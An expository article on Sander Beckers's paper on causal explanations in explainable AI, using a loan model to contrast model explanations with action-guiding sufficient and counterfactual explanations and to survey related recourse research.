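# Sander Beckers on causal explanations and explainable AI

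## Explaining a model or guiding an action: the choice that comes first

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods for explaining the outputs of machine learning models. These models learn from past cases to predict an outcome, such as whether an applicant will get a loan, from a set of inputs. The most accurate models are often too complicated for anyone to follow. A developer may want an explanation in order to check the model for errors, while a rejected applicant usually wants to know what to do next. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Sander Beckers (2022) argues that the two need different kinds of explanation, and that the applicant's kind requires causal knowledge that the model does not supply.

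Beckers was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Tübingen when he wrote the paper, and has worked at University College London since 2025. According to his curriculum vitae, he has worked on how to define causation since his doctorate at Leuven, finished in 2016. He began the paper during a fellowship on medical AI, for which he proposed, in *Accountability in Medical Autonomous Expert Systems*, to use causal models to interpret how AI systems reach their decisions. By 2022 he was using causal models to represent the world that those systems make predictions about.

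### A loan as a causal model

His main example is a loan application, which he adapted from *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, a paper on how to advise people after an unfavourable automated decision. Call the applicant's income X1, savings X2 and initial deposit X3. X4 records whether the applicant has a safety deposit box, and Y whether the bank grants the loan. All amounts are zero or more. Three rules connect them:

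- The bank grants the loan (Y = 1) if X1 + 5·X2 − 225,000 is above 0.
- Savings come from income and the initial deposit: X2 = 0.3·X1 + X3.
- Customers take out a box (X4 = 1) if their savings exceed 1,000,000.

A causal model consists of variables and equations of this sort. Unlike the equations of ordinary algebra, these run from cause to effect, so income helps determine savings but not the reverse. Income and the initial deposit have no causes inside the model. Their values depend on background factors such as the applicant's job or family, and Beckers calls a particular setting of those factors a context. The context and the equations together determine the value of every variable. For example, an applicant with an income of 75,000 and an initial deposit of 2,500 has savings of 25,000. Her total is 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 too low, so the bank rejects her application.

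An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding that variable's own equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. If a relative tops up the applicant's savings to 45,001, the savings equation no longer applies to her, but the loan equation still does. Five times 45,001 is 225,005, so she gets the loan whatever her income.

Beckers sorts questions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung holds observations, such as whether people with large savings tend to get loans. The middle rung holds interventions, such as whether a person will get a loan if someone raises her savings to 45,001. The top rung holds questions about what would have happened. Suppose the refused applicant asks whether an income of 90,000 would have got her the loan. To answer, one first works out the context from what is known about her (savings of 25,000 minus 30% of her income leave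 a deposit of 2,500), then changes her income to 90,000 and solves the equations again. Her savings would have been 29,500 and her total 237,500, so she would have got the loan.

Developers optimise standard machine learning models for the lowest rung only. Someone who acts after a refusal needs an answer from the top one.

### What a model explanation leaves out

The most popular XAI tools use feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its part in a single prediction. One of them, LIME, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near one case. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that when the simple model is linear, its coefficients serve as the scores. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the other well-known tool, SHAP, whose scores add up to a fixed quantity such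 as the prediction. Beckers objects to using either tool for action-guiding explanations, which have to be correct about what will happen if a person acts, but not to using them for model explanations, which account for why the model gave this output for this input.

The loan equations show how much explaining a model can differ from guiding an action. Suppose a bank's model has learned the loan equation perfectly. A linear fit to its total would score income at 1 and savings at 5. This describes the model exactly, because raising the income entry by one dollar while leaving the other entries alone raises the total by one. But when a person earns an extra dollar, the total rises by 2.50, because thirty cents of that dollar go into savings and savings count five times. The share that people save is a fact about them, so it can't be found by probing the bank's formula.

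Beckers's own illustration uses the deposit box and another XAI method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) present in *Anchors*. They explain a prediction by finding an if-then rule, called an anchor, that applies to the case and under which the model almost always makes the same prediction (in at least 95% of comparable cases, in their experiments). For a model trained on data from the Lending Club website, one anchor was that a credit score of 649 or lower yields the prediction "bad loan". To test a rule on tabular data, they fix the entries that appear in the rule and sample the rest of the row as a whole from a validation dataset.

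By that test, "has a deposit box, so gets the loan" is a perfect anchor. Everyone with a box has savings above 1,000,000, and five times that is far beyond 225,000. A machine learning model could pick up the rule and never make a mistake on a real customer. As advice it is absurd. If the refused applicant rents a box, her savings are still 25,000 and she is still 25,000 short, because the box appears nowhere in the loan equation. (A bank that decided by the learned rule would be a different case, and belongs with counterfactual explanations.)

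None of this shows that Ribeiro and colleagues made an error. They wanted to help people predict what a model will do and ran a user study to test that, and the box rule would serve such users well. The mistake is to treat a sufficient condition for a prediction as instructions for how to act.

People are evidently tempted to draw causal conclusions from explanations of predictive models, since the SHAP project publishes a warning against it. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 subscribers and trained a model to predict who would renew. SHAP showed that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal less likely. The pattern appears because people who need the product use it heavily, report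 its bugs and renew anyway. Scott Lundberg, who co-created SHAP, co-wrote the article, so its warning is better evidence than a critic's complaint would be.

In medicine, this mistake could hurt someone. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to predict kidney disease. Given one patient with the disease and one without, the model would assign the higher risk to the one with the disease about 80% of the time. SHAP ranked insulin prescription as the most important input, although insulin has no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes causes both, and the model had no data on diabetes. Smoking, a real cause, came last because it acts through hypertension, and the model already had data on hypertension. A doctor who read the ranking as advice might take patients off insulin. Both teams wrote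 the equations behind their data, so they know which effects are real. Their examples show that a model can predict fairly well and still mislead in this way, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

### What Beckers assumes

An action-guiding explanation therefore needs a causal model of what Beckers calls the target system, the part of the world that the machine learning model makes predictions about. He assumes that this causal model is fully known and deterministic, so the context settles every value, and that the inputs leave out nothing that matters to the outcome. The kidney example violates the last assumption because its inputs omit diabetes.

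A further requirement is that the causal model agrees with the machine learning model on how to classify every observation. This asks for less than it may seem to. Nobody has both a deposit box and savings of 25,000, so a learned function can return anything at all for that combination and still agree with the causal model on every real customer. That gap is what lets the box mislead. (Beckers's formal definition covers all combinations of input values, and read literally no function could satisfy it for combinations that the causal model rules out. His informal wording, agreement on observations, is the one to go by.)

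These are large assumptions, and Beckers admits that fully specified causal models are "notoriously hard to come by". He analyses what an explanation should contain and leaves obtaining one to others. Some of that work already existed. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats the causal equations as unknown and takes a probabilistic approach to advice. Beckers has since dropped the assumption of determinism. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) covers models in which causes fix only the probabilities of their effects. It also discusses a rule for reasoning back from what happened, under which causes that actually produced a value are treated as certain to produce it.

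Many methods that offer advice avoid needing a causal model by assuming what Beckers calls Independence, which means that no input variable causally affects another. A developer can then change one input, leave the others as they were, rerun the machine learning model and pass on the result as advice. Karimi and colleagues prove that such advice always secures the desired prediction when no input depends on another, but they add that this condition is unrealistic. In one of their examples, a team is choosing where to plant rice. Moving the paddy uphill also makes it colder, by perhaps one degree Celsius per hundred metres, so a method that varies only altitude may recommend a move that does not improve the yield. In the loan example, Independence fails for income and savings, for the deposit and savings, and for savings and the box. Beckers thinks it rarely holds, and his theorems show that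 several different notions of explanation become indistinguishable under it.

Independent inputs would not have fixed the kidney model, however. Insulin affected none of the other inputs there, and the problem came from an unmeasured common cause. Anyone who wants to act on a model's output has to consider hidden causes as well as links between the inputs.

### Is all of XAI about causes?

Two more recent statements draw different conclusions from the same division. One is *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the Causality in Healthcare AI Hub (CHAI), a British research programme that lists Beckers as part of it. It tells clinicians that "XAI explains the model, not the world". Its example is a model that correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous. ReX, an explanation tool whose development is led by a CHAI researcher, revealed that the model had relied on the patient's eyeball, which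 caused the classification but not the tumour.

This improves on Beckers's distinction. He describes model explanations as associational, but anyone with access to a model can experiment on it by changing its inputs and observing its output. ReX, for example, looks for the parts of an image that are sufficient for the model's classification, and the result is a causal finding about the model. Whether an explanation is causal is separate from whether it concerns the world, and a patient or an applicant should act on it only if both are true.

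Karimi (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that all of XAI is really causal inquiry. Karimi thinks researchers cannot agree on what a correct explanation is because they seldom try to find the causal model that would settle the question. Karimi sorts XAI's questions into six, about the data, the model and individual decisions, and offers two theorems: that someone who has the true causal model can answer all six accurately and completely, and that someone whose model differs from the true one will get at least one wrong.

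The theorems are too weak to support the slogan. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as the one that the true causal model gives, so the first result is nearly true by definition. The second assumes that any two causal models differ in their answer to at least one of the six questions. Karimi reasonably defends the exercise as setting an ideal against which to measure real methods, but what it takes to answer all six questions is a poor guide to what any one of them requires. In the loan example, a person can know from the loan equation alone that savings of 45,001 guarantee the loan, without knowing where savings come from. Only advice about income or the initial deposit needs the savings equation too. Karimi also concedes that correlations may be enough for someone who merely wants to spot patterns, biases or anomalies, which brings the position fairly close to Beckers's own.

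These endorsements are also not independent. Karimi co-wrote the paper behind the loan example and commented on a draft of Beckers's paper, and Beckers now works at CHAI. The SHAP article is still the stronger evidence.

### The test an explanation has to pass

Beckers takes his standard for a causal explanation from the philosopher James Woodward. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward holds that an explanation must answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question" by showing what difference changes in the factors it cites would have made to the outcome. The deposit box fails this test because the bank would still grant a millionaire the loan without it. Savings pass because the loan equation gives the bank's decision for every amount the applicant might have had.

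Beckers sets out to formalize this idea, and adds that an explanation must also name the variables that nobody may manipulate if it is to hold. He calls these variables safeguarded, and distinguishes safeguarding a variable from holding it fixed. Suppose someone tells the refused applicant that an income of 90,000 will get her the loan. If she safeguards her savings, she lets the savings equation determine them, so they rise to 29,500 and the bank approves. If she holds her savings at 25,000 by spending the rest, she has intervened on them. Her total is then 215,000 and the bank refuses her again, which she couldn't have foreseen from an explanation that mentions only her income.

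## What guarantees an outcome: sufficient explanations

Suppose an adviser tells a prospective applicant that her income of 50,000 and initial deposit of 25,000 are enough to get a loan. Her savings are 15,000 + 25,000 = 40,000 and her total is 250,000, which is 25,000 above the bank's threshold, so the adviser is right. The adviser assumed that she would leave her savings alone, but she takes the advice to mean that she doesn't need such large savings, and spends 20,000 before she applies. Her total falls to 150,000, which is 75,000 too low, and the bank refuses her. Beckers thinks she would have every right to be upset.

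### Weak, direct and strong sufficiency

Beckers separates three things that "enough" can mean. Values x of some variables X are weakly sufficient for an outcome if setting X to x produces the outcome in every context, as long as nobody intervenes on anything else. In symbols, with M for the causal model, u for a context and Y = y for the outcome:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x] Y = y, for every u

The square brackets contain the intervention, and ⊨ means that what follows is true in that model and context. The applicant's income and deposit meet this condition, because together they make her savings 40,000 as long as nobody intervenes on the savings.

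Values are directly sufficient if they produce the outcome whatever anyone does to the remaining variables, C:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, C ← c] Y = y, for every u and every c

Income and deposit don't guarantee the loan here, since someone can set the savings to 20,000. Savings of 45,001 guarantee it at any income.

Accepting only direct sufficiency would exclude causes that act only indirectly. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) points out that a directly sufficient set with nothing superfluous in it can contain only variables that appear in the outcome's own equation. The initial deposit affects the loan only through savings, so it could never be part of such an explanation, even though it helps people get loans.

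His solution is strong sufficiency, which adds a set N of safeguarded variables. N always includes the outcome. Values x are strongly sufficient along N if they fix every variable in N, whatever anyone does to the variables outside X and N:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, C ← c] N = n, for every u and every c

Here C contains only those outside variables, and n is a single list of values that includes Y = y. Beckers describes N as a network that carries the effect of X to the outcome. In the example, N consists of savings and the loan decision. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 fix savings at 40,000 and the decision at yes. The only variable outside N is the safety deposit box, which affects neither savings nor the decision.

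A sufficient explanation then consists of both the values and the safeguarded variables. The adviser should have told her that her income and deposit guarantee the loan as long as nobody interferes with her savings. She would then have known that spending 20,000 broke the condition.

Explanations can also contain too much. Explanation A dominates explanation B if both explain the same outcome, B cites every variable that A cites, and B safeguards every variable that A safeguards. An explanation of an actual case is good if no other explanation that is true of the case dominates it. If the adviser added that the applicant has no deposit box, or asked her to safeguard the box, the explanation would no longer be good.

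A case can have several good explanations. This applicant's income of 50,000 and savings of 40,000 also guarantee the loan, and this explanation leaves only the decision itself to safeguard. Given this explanation, she would not have spent the 20,000. She would also have been more cautious than necessary, because with her income any savings above 35,000 are enough.

### Is the definition too strict?

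Beckers remarks in passing that an income of 200,000 is not a sufficient explanation of getting the loan. He doesn't say why, but it follows from his definition. Since deposits can't be negative, an income of 200,000 produces savings of at least 60,000, which bring the total to at least 500,000. The income is weakly sufficient because it guarantees the loan to anyone who leaves her savings alone. But it is not directly sufficient, because someone who earns 200,000 and has spent all her savings is 25,000 short.

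An income of 200,000 is not strongly sufficient either. Savings would have to be among the safeguarded variables, and the values in an explanation must fix each of those at one exact amount. With an income of 200,000, savings equal 60,000 plus the deposit, so the amount still depends on the deposit.

| Proposed guarantee of the loan | Weakly sufficient | Strongly sufficient | Directly sufficient |
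|---|---|---|---|
| Savings of 45,001 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Income of 50,000 and deposit of 25,000 | Yes | Yes, with savings safeguarded | No |
| Income of 200,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Having a safety deposit box | No | No | No |

Any income above 90,000 guarantees the loan to someone who leaves her savings alone, because her total is then at least 2.5 times her income. Only an income above 225,000 guarantees it whatever happens to her savings. For incomes between those figures, an explanation that cites only income does not satisfy the definition.

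This drawback is real but limited. Suppose someone has an income of 200,000, savings of 70,000 and a deposit of 10,000. One good explanation of her loan cites her income and deposit and safeguards her savings, although she would have got the loan with no deposit. So a "good" explanation can mention something that makes no difference. A better explanation is available to her, since her savings guarantee the loan by themselves. But the definition rules out the simplest true advice about income, which is to earn 200,000 and leave the savings alone.

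One reason for requiring exact values is that Beckers proves strong sufficiency amounts to a chain of direct guarantees. An income of 100,000 and a deposit of 20,000 guarantee savings of exactly 50,000 whatever happens to the box, and savings of 50,000 guarantee the loan whatever happens to anything else. A range would work just as well for the middle link. An income of 200,000 guarantees savings of 60,000 or more whatever happens to the deposit and the box, and savings of 60,000 or more guarantee the loan whatever happens to anything else. Beckers notes that his definitions extend easily to outcomes of the form "one of these values", but he leaves this out for simplicity. Extending safeguarded variables in the same way would let the income of 200,000 count as strongly sufficient for the loan.

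Beckers also mentions a condition between weak and strong sufficiency, under which only the outcome has to stay the same when variables outside the network vary. The income of 200,000 meets this condition. He doesn't adopt it because it doesn't give a sensible definition of causation on its own, but that reason doesn't count against using it for advice.

### What existing methods guarantee

Beckers matches weak sufficiency to methods that use Pearl's probability of sufficiency. This is the probability that the outcome would have occurred if someone had set X to x, given that X actually had some other value x′ and the outcome did not occur. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, apply it to loans. In their example, a rejected applicant called Maeve would have had a 28% chance of approval if the purpose of the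 loan had been furniture. Their method needs a causal diagram, which shows what affects what, but not the equations. They can calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability from the diagram and past decisions, and its exact value if raising the attribute never turns an approval into a refusal and the data cover the relevant common causes.

Even a score of 100% is a weaker guarantee than weak sufficiency, because it covers only refused applicants who fit a certain description. For example, the bank refuses everyone with an income of 75,000 and a deposit of 2,500. Raising their income to 90,000 would get them all the loan, so the score is 100%. But an income of 90,000 is not weakly sufficient, because someone with that income and no deposit reaches exactly 225,000, and the bank requires more than that.

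Beckers puts *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) in the same group, but it fits less well. Its probability of sufficiency is an ordinary conditional probability, the share of cases with the outcome among those that meet some condition. The user chooses which cases to count. If they are real customers, the safety deposit box scores 100%, just as it made a perfect anchor. Watson and colleagues prove that their measure can reproduce Pearl's for a single yes-or-no cause, but only when the user generates the cases by intervening in a causal model.

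Their method works well as a tool for explaining models. They ran it on 100 cases from a German credit dataset and required explanations that preserve the prediction at least 90% of the time. The method met that standard in every case, while the Anchors method missed it in 14% of cases.

For direct sufficiency, Beckers points to prime-implicant explanations, citing Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) and Darwiche and Hirth (2020). A prime implicant is a minimal set of input values that fixes a classifier's output whatever the other inputs are.

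However, direct sufficiency concerns the equation that actually determines the outcome, while a prime implicant concerns whatever function the classifier has learned. If the classifier outputs yes for every row with a deposit box, then having a box is a prime implicant, even though renting one doesn't help the applicant. Checking every combination of the other inputs protects the applicant against later changes to those inputs, but not against the classifier being wrong about combinations that no real customer has.

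### Why the difference disappears when inputs are independent

In Theorem 1, Beckers shows that weak, strong and direct sufficiency are equivalent if no input causally affects another. Direct sufficiency always implies strong sufficiency, which always implies weak sufficiency, so he only has to prove that weak sufficiency implies direct sufficiency in this case.

Suppose the values x are weakly sufficient, and let c be any combination of values for the other inputs. Under Independence, each of those inputs depends only on its own background factor, so some context produces exactly c. Setting X to x in that context leaves the other inputs at c, and the outcome occurs because x is weakly sufficient. The outcome depends only on the inputs, so it would also occur in any other context if X were set to x and the other inputs to c. Since c could be any combination, x is directly sufficient.

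In the loan model, if Independence held and savings depended only on background factors, some applicant would earn 200,000 and have no savings, and the bank would refuse her. An income of 200,000 would then not even be weakly sufficient for approval. With the real savings equation, no context produces such an applicant, and she exists only if someone spends the money. Independence removes this distinction between situations that arise by themselves and those that people bring about. Under Independence, changing one input never changes another, so leaving the others alone is the same as holding them fixed. Beckers's results about counterfactual explanations and actual causes rest on the same fact.

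Watson and colleagues give a small example of how much the assumption can change the advice. They looked for changes that might reverse the decision for one refused applicant in the German data, a 23-year-old man. When they treated the inputs as independent, age appeared only in combination with something else, such as being 65 and owning a home. When they let each change affect other variables through an assumed causal model, being 24 appeared on its own as the easiest option. They set the required probability of success to zero, so neither list guarantees that the decision would be reversed.

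### Sufficient explanations of images

Research on image classifiers relies heavily on Independence. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern assume that no pixel affects another, though they admit this is generally untrue. For example, if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show an eye. They adopt the assumption because it makes explanations much easier to find. It also lets them simplify their definition, which requires some part of a sufficient explanation to belong to an actual cause of the classification. They prove that when pixels are independent, this requirement usually holds automatically, so checking sufficiency and minimality is enough.

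Kelly and Chockler (2025) make the same assumption in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They list Beckers's paper among those that share the assumption, although he calls it an extreme limitation. They prove that causal explanations that hold in every context are the same as prime-implicant explanations, as one would expect from Beckers's theorem.

Their experiments establish only that certain pixels are sufficient against a blank background. To find these pixels, they start from a blank image and add pixels from the original, the most influential first, until the classifier gives the original answer. Across three classifiers and three datasets, this took 2,173 pixels on average, about 4% of an image. These pixels may not be sufficient against another background. In one photograph of a ladybug, adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph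 (the paper gives both figures) changed the answer to a newt. The classifier can also have very little confidence in the answer. For a picture of a washbasin, its confidence fell from 0.6 on the whole image to 0.04 on the sufficient pixels. Matching the original confidence took about 53% of the image on average.

Assuming independence does less harm here than in the loan example. Pixels in photographs depend on one another, but a researcher testing a classifier can change some and leave the rest alone. The assumption therefore holds in the experiment, and the result is a fair account of the classifier. It would mislead only someone who took it as a claim about the cats or ladybugs themselves.

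### The difficulty of finding a guarantee

Explanations that strictly guarantee a prediction often include too many inputs to tell people much, so many researchers settle for a guarantee that holds with high probability. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study how hard such explanations are to compute. They look for a minimal set of inputs such that, among cases sharing those values, the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability. Like Watson's measure, this test selects cases that have those values instead of intervening to set them, so the deposit box can pass it.

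Some of their results also assume independent inputs, but in the statistical sense that knowing one input reveals nothing about another. Insulin and smoking could be statistically dependent because of a shared cause, even if neither affects the other. Their guarantees about coming close to the smallest possible set need this assumption, though some of their results on finding a minimal set don't.

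Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always find a minimal probabilistic explanation of a single prediction, even for a decision tree. For neural networks, no efficient method can guarantee an explanation within a fixed factor of the smallest size, even when the data consist of a single case. But Bassan and colleagues prove that if the explanation only has to preserve predictions on average over a whole dataset, a simple procedure that drops inputs one at a time can efficiently find a minimal set for any model that makes its predictions efficiently. This helps an auditor who wants to know which inputs a bank's model relies on overall, but not an applicant who wants an explanation of one decision.

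## What would have had to differ: counterfactual explanations

A sufficient explanation gives what guarantees an outcome, but an applicant the bank has turned down usually wants to know what would have changed its decision. A counterfactual explanation gives the variables that would have had to differ and the values they would have needed. For example, someone might tell the applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 that she would have got the loan if she had earned more. How much more she would have needed to earn depends on what the speaker assumes about her savings.

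### Three readings of "if she had earned more"

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought counterfactual explanations into XAI in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They look for the closest input that gets a different output, and leave every entry the explanation doesn't mention unchanged. On this reading, the applicant's savings stay at 25,000 and add 125,000 to her total, so her income has to exceed 100,000.

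Researchers on causation usually leave the other variables alone instead, so that they respond to the change. Karimi and colleagues brought this reading to algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how to change an unfavourable automated decision. The applicant's deposit is 2,500, so her savings would be 30% of her new income plus 2,500, and her total would be 2.5 times her income plus 12,500. Her income then only has to exceed 85,000. (Beckers gives the two incomes as 100,000 and 85,000, but these bring the total to exactly 225,000, and the bank requires more. Incomes of 100,001 and 85,001 are enough.)

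A variable can also matter on one reading and not at all on the other. If the applicant's initial deposit had been 7,501, her savings would have been 30,001 and she would have got the loan. But with her savings held at 25,000, no initial deposit would have got her the loan.

The advice to earn 85,001 fails more easily than the advice to earn 100,001. An income of 85,001 brings the applicant's total to only 225,002.50, so the bank would refuse her again if she spent even one dollar of her savings. With an income of 100,001, her savings would rise to about 32,500, and she could spend 7,500 of that without being refused.

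A third reading lets the speaker choose which variables to hold fixed. It comes from the latest version of a definition of actual causation by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. The speaker names a witness W, a set of variables that stay at their actual values w while X changes from x to x′. The outcome y counterfactually depends on X if

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] Y ≠ y

and no smaller set of variables than X would do. If the witness contains every other variable, this is the first reading, and if it is empty, this is the second. For the income of 100,001, the witness only needs to contain savings, since the deposit and the safety deposit box make no difference once savings are fixed.

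Existing XAI methods rarely offer this choice. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation and show that nearly all existing methods produce only one. These methods find new values that change the output when substituted into a person's row, with the rest of the row left as it was, which is the first reading. Another type identifies what would have to change for the output to differ, without giving a replacement value. If a program suggests the beach on hot days and only then, the heat is an explanation of this type, because any other temperature would change the suggestion. None of the five types uses a causal model, so none accounts for how a change in income would affect savings.

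### Beckers's definition

Naming the witness tells the applicant what the speaker held fixed, but it doesn't tell her to leave her savings alone. Beckers therefore builds counterfactual explanations out of sufficient explanations, which already name the safeguarded variables. In his Definition 12, X = x rather than X = x′ is a counterfactual explanation of the outcome y, relative to a witness W = w and a safeguarded network N, if two conditions hold:

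- The values x and w, with N safeguarded, are a sufficient explanation of y, and they are the actual values.
- The values x′ and w, with the same N safeguarded, are a sufficient explanation of a different outcome.

The refused applicant's income of 75,000 and deposit of 2,500 fix her savings at 25,000 and guarantee a refusal. With the same deposit, an income of 85,001 would fix her savings at about 28,000 and guarantee approval. Both guarantees hold only if nobody interferes with her savings. A complete explanation would be that, with her deposit of 2,500, she would have got the loan on an income of 85,001, as long as her savings had continued to depend on her income and deposit as before.

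The same format covers the other two explanations:

| What would have differed | Witness | Safeguarded, besides the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 100,001 rather than 75,000 | Savings of 25,000 | Nothing |
| Income of 85,001 rather than 75,000 | Deposit of 2,500 | Savings |
| Deposit of 7,501 rather than 2,500 | Income of 75,000 | Savings |

All three are good explanations in Beckers's sense, since none contains anything superfluous. The definition specifies what each one relies on but not which one to use, so the applicant can pick the one whose conditions she can meet.

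Beckers shows in Theorem 2 that an outcome counterfactually depends on a variable, in Halpern's sense, exactly when some witness and some network make the change in that variable a good counterfactual explanation. To turn a dependence into an explanation, Beckers adds to the witness the variables that have no causes inside the model. Together with the changed variable, these determine all the others. The requirement to give exact values, which kept an income of 200,000 from counting as a sufficient explanation, is not a problem here because the refused applicant's deposit is known and the explanation can cite it.

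By Theorem 3, the three readings coincide under Independence, for the same reason that the three kinds of sufficiency do. A developer who wrongly assumed Independence would tell the refused applicant to earn 100,001. The applicant would get the loan, but only after raising her income by 15,000 more than necessary. In other cases, such as the rice paddy, the mistake can make the advice fail.

### Understanding or contesting a refusal

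Some people want an explanation only to learn why the bank refused them or whether they have grounds to object. For them the first reading is more useful than Beckers's criticism suggests, because changing one entry and rerunning the bank's model can show what caused its output. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) likewise see auditing as the main use of counterfactual explanations that ignore causal links between inputs.

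However, the applicant usually learns only part of why she was refused. Even if the explanation mentions only her income, her age may also have counted against her. To decide whether to challenge the refusal over her age, she needs to know all its causes, and a search for the closest change that reverses the output may miss some of them.

Beckers has since narrowed his position. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) still treat changes as interventions when the aim is recourse, but they propose backtracking counterfactuals for explanations that help someone understand, diagnose or contest a decision. In a deterministic model, things can only have turned out differently if some equation failed to hold or the context was different. Interventions override an equation and keep the context, while backtracking counterfactuals change the context and keep all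 the equations.

The deposit box example shows that the two readings of a counterfactual can give opposite answers. Suppose the refused applicant had had a box. If that means someone rented one for her, the bank would still have refused the loan. If it means she had one while the equations still held, her savings must have been above 1,000,000, and she would have got the loan.

We can also backtrack from the outcome and ask what would most likely have been different about the applicant if the bank had approved her. Intervening on the decision can't answer this, because it leaves her income and savings as they were. Many combinations of income and deposit would have led to approval, so the answer requires a rule for how probable each alternative context is, given the actual one. Suppose the probability falls as the sum of the squared changes in income and deposit grows. The most probable approved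 version of the applicant then has an income just above 77,000 and a deposit just above 6,500. If incomes vary more than deposits, the answer shifts towards a higher income and a smaller deposit. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest some properties that such a rule might have but leave the choice open, so two people using the same causal model could explain the refusal differently.

Backtracking requires less causal knowledge than intervention does. One has to know how the context determines each variable, but not which variables affect which. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe two variables that always equal the same background factor. The first might cause the second, the second might cause the first, or the factor might cause both directly. In all three cases, if one variable had been different with the equations intact, the other would have been different too. But setting the first variable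 from outside changes the second only if the first causes the second. Backtracking therefore doesn't require knowing which case holds, but for the same reason it doesn't show which variable to act on.

### Winning the loan without becoming creditworthy

The loan example conflates whether the bank approves an applicant with whether she is creditworthy, and the two can differ. Suppose the bank stops using the loan equation and decides by a learned model that approves everyone with a deposit box. Renting a box would then get the refused applicant her loan without making her any better able to repay it. The box would be a real cause of the decision, and an explanation that recommended renting one would satisfy Definition 12.

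Beckers's definitions work for either outcome, so users have to decide which one Y stands for. The choice matters even to an applicant who only wants the money, because banks retrain their models. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when many people follow advice based on a model, which is then retrained on their data. In its example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs. Good programmers tend to have a master's degree or a busy record on GitHub, a site where people share code. Studying for a degree teaches people to program, but a busy record is only a sign of skill, and software can fake one by posting changes every day. If many applicants do this, the record stops indicating skill. The retrained model then gives it no weight, and the company rejects the people who followed the advice.

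König and colleagues compare three kinds of advice. Standard counterfactual explanations give the smallest change in the inputs that reverses the prediction. Causal recourse gives the easiest action that reverses it, including through the action's effects on other inputs. Improvement-focused recourse gives the easiest action that is likely to make the person qualified. They tested all three on five kinds of simulated equations and on a model of college admissions fitted to real grades. They then retrained each model on data in which a third of the cases were people who had followed the advice. In the admissions test, retraining lowered the acceptance rate of those people by nearly 80% under both standard explanations and causal recourse. Under improvement-focused recourse, retraining did not change acceptance rates in any of the tests.

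The researchers had made the sign of being qualified easier to change than the cause, so the first two methods always recommended changing the sign. Different assumptions about how hard each was to change could have produced a smaller drop. Causal recourse takes account of how inputs affect one another, but it still did no better than standard explanations. Both methods aimed to change the prediction, which was enough to make their advice fail.

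Advice to change a real cause can fail as well. In another of their examples, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, and the company accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. The people it rejects have no degree and tend to work poorly on their own. If they all get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the degree-holders in the data, only about 48% of degree-holders are qualified, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree. König and colleagues prove that improvement-focused advice avoids this problem under certain conditions, for example if the effects of the causes and the hidden traits add up.

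Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, look at the problem from the bank's side and seek a model that stays the same when the bank retrains it on people who have followed its advice. They simulated this with a partly artificial loan dataset and with the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. An ordinary model's prediction errors grew relative to the stable model's as people responded more strongly to advice. Simple retraining produced a stable model within a few rounds on the Taiwanese data, but never did so on the loan data when responses were strong.

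No client in Taiwan received advice, and Avasarala and colleagues used a regression model to generate the scores that represent creditworthiness. Their results show how retraining behaves if the assumed causal effects are right, but they are not evidence that anyone became better at repaying.

### Advice under an uncertain causal graph

Improvement-focused recourse needs even more causal knowledge than Beckers's loan advice, because it depends on what makes people creditworthy as well as how their features affect one another. Several causal graphs often fit the same data equally well. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank cannot tell whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more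 effort but works under both.

The refused loan applicant faces a similar choice if the bank doubts its savings equation. An income of 85,001 gets her the loan only if her savings rise as the equation predicts, whereas 100,001 is enough as long as her savings don't fall. The higher target is therefore safer advice, even though it comes from the reading that seemed cruder.

Insisting on safety leaves some people without advice. In one test, Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 20 variables each, and 20 causal graphs fitted the data equally well. When an action had to work under all 20 graphs, they found one for 341 people, and it actually worked for 251 of them. Requiring it to work under only 16 graphs raised the number of people with an action to 436, but the action worked for only 184 of them, because the true graph could be among the four under which it failed. All 436 actions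 had passed a fresh check against the equations fitted to the candidate graphs, so passing such a check is weak evidence that an action works if the relaxed rule can exclude the true graph.

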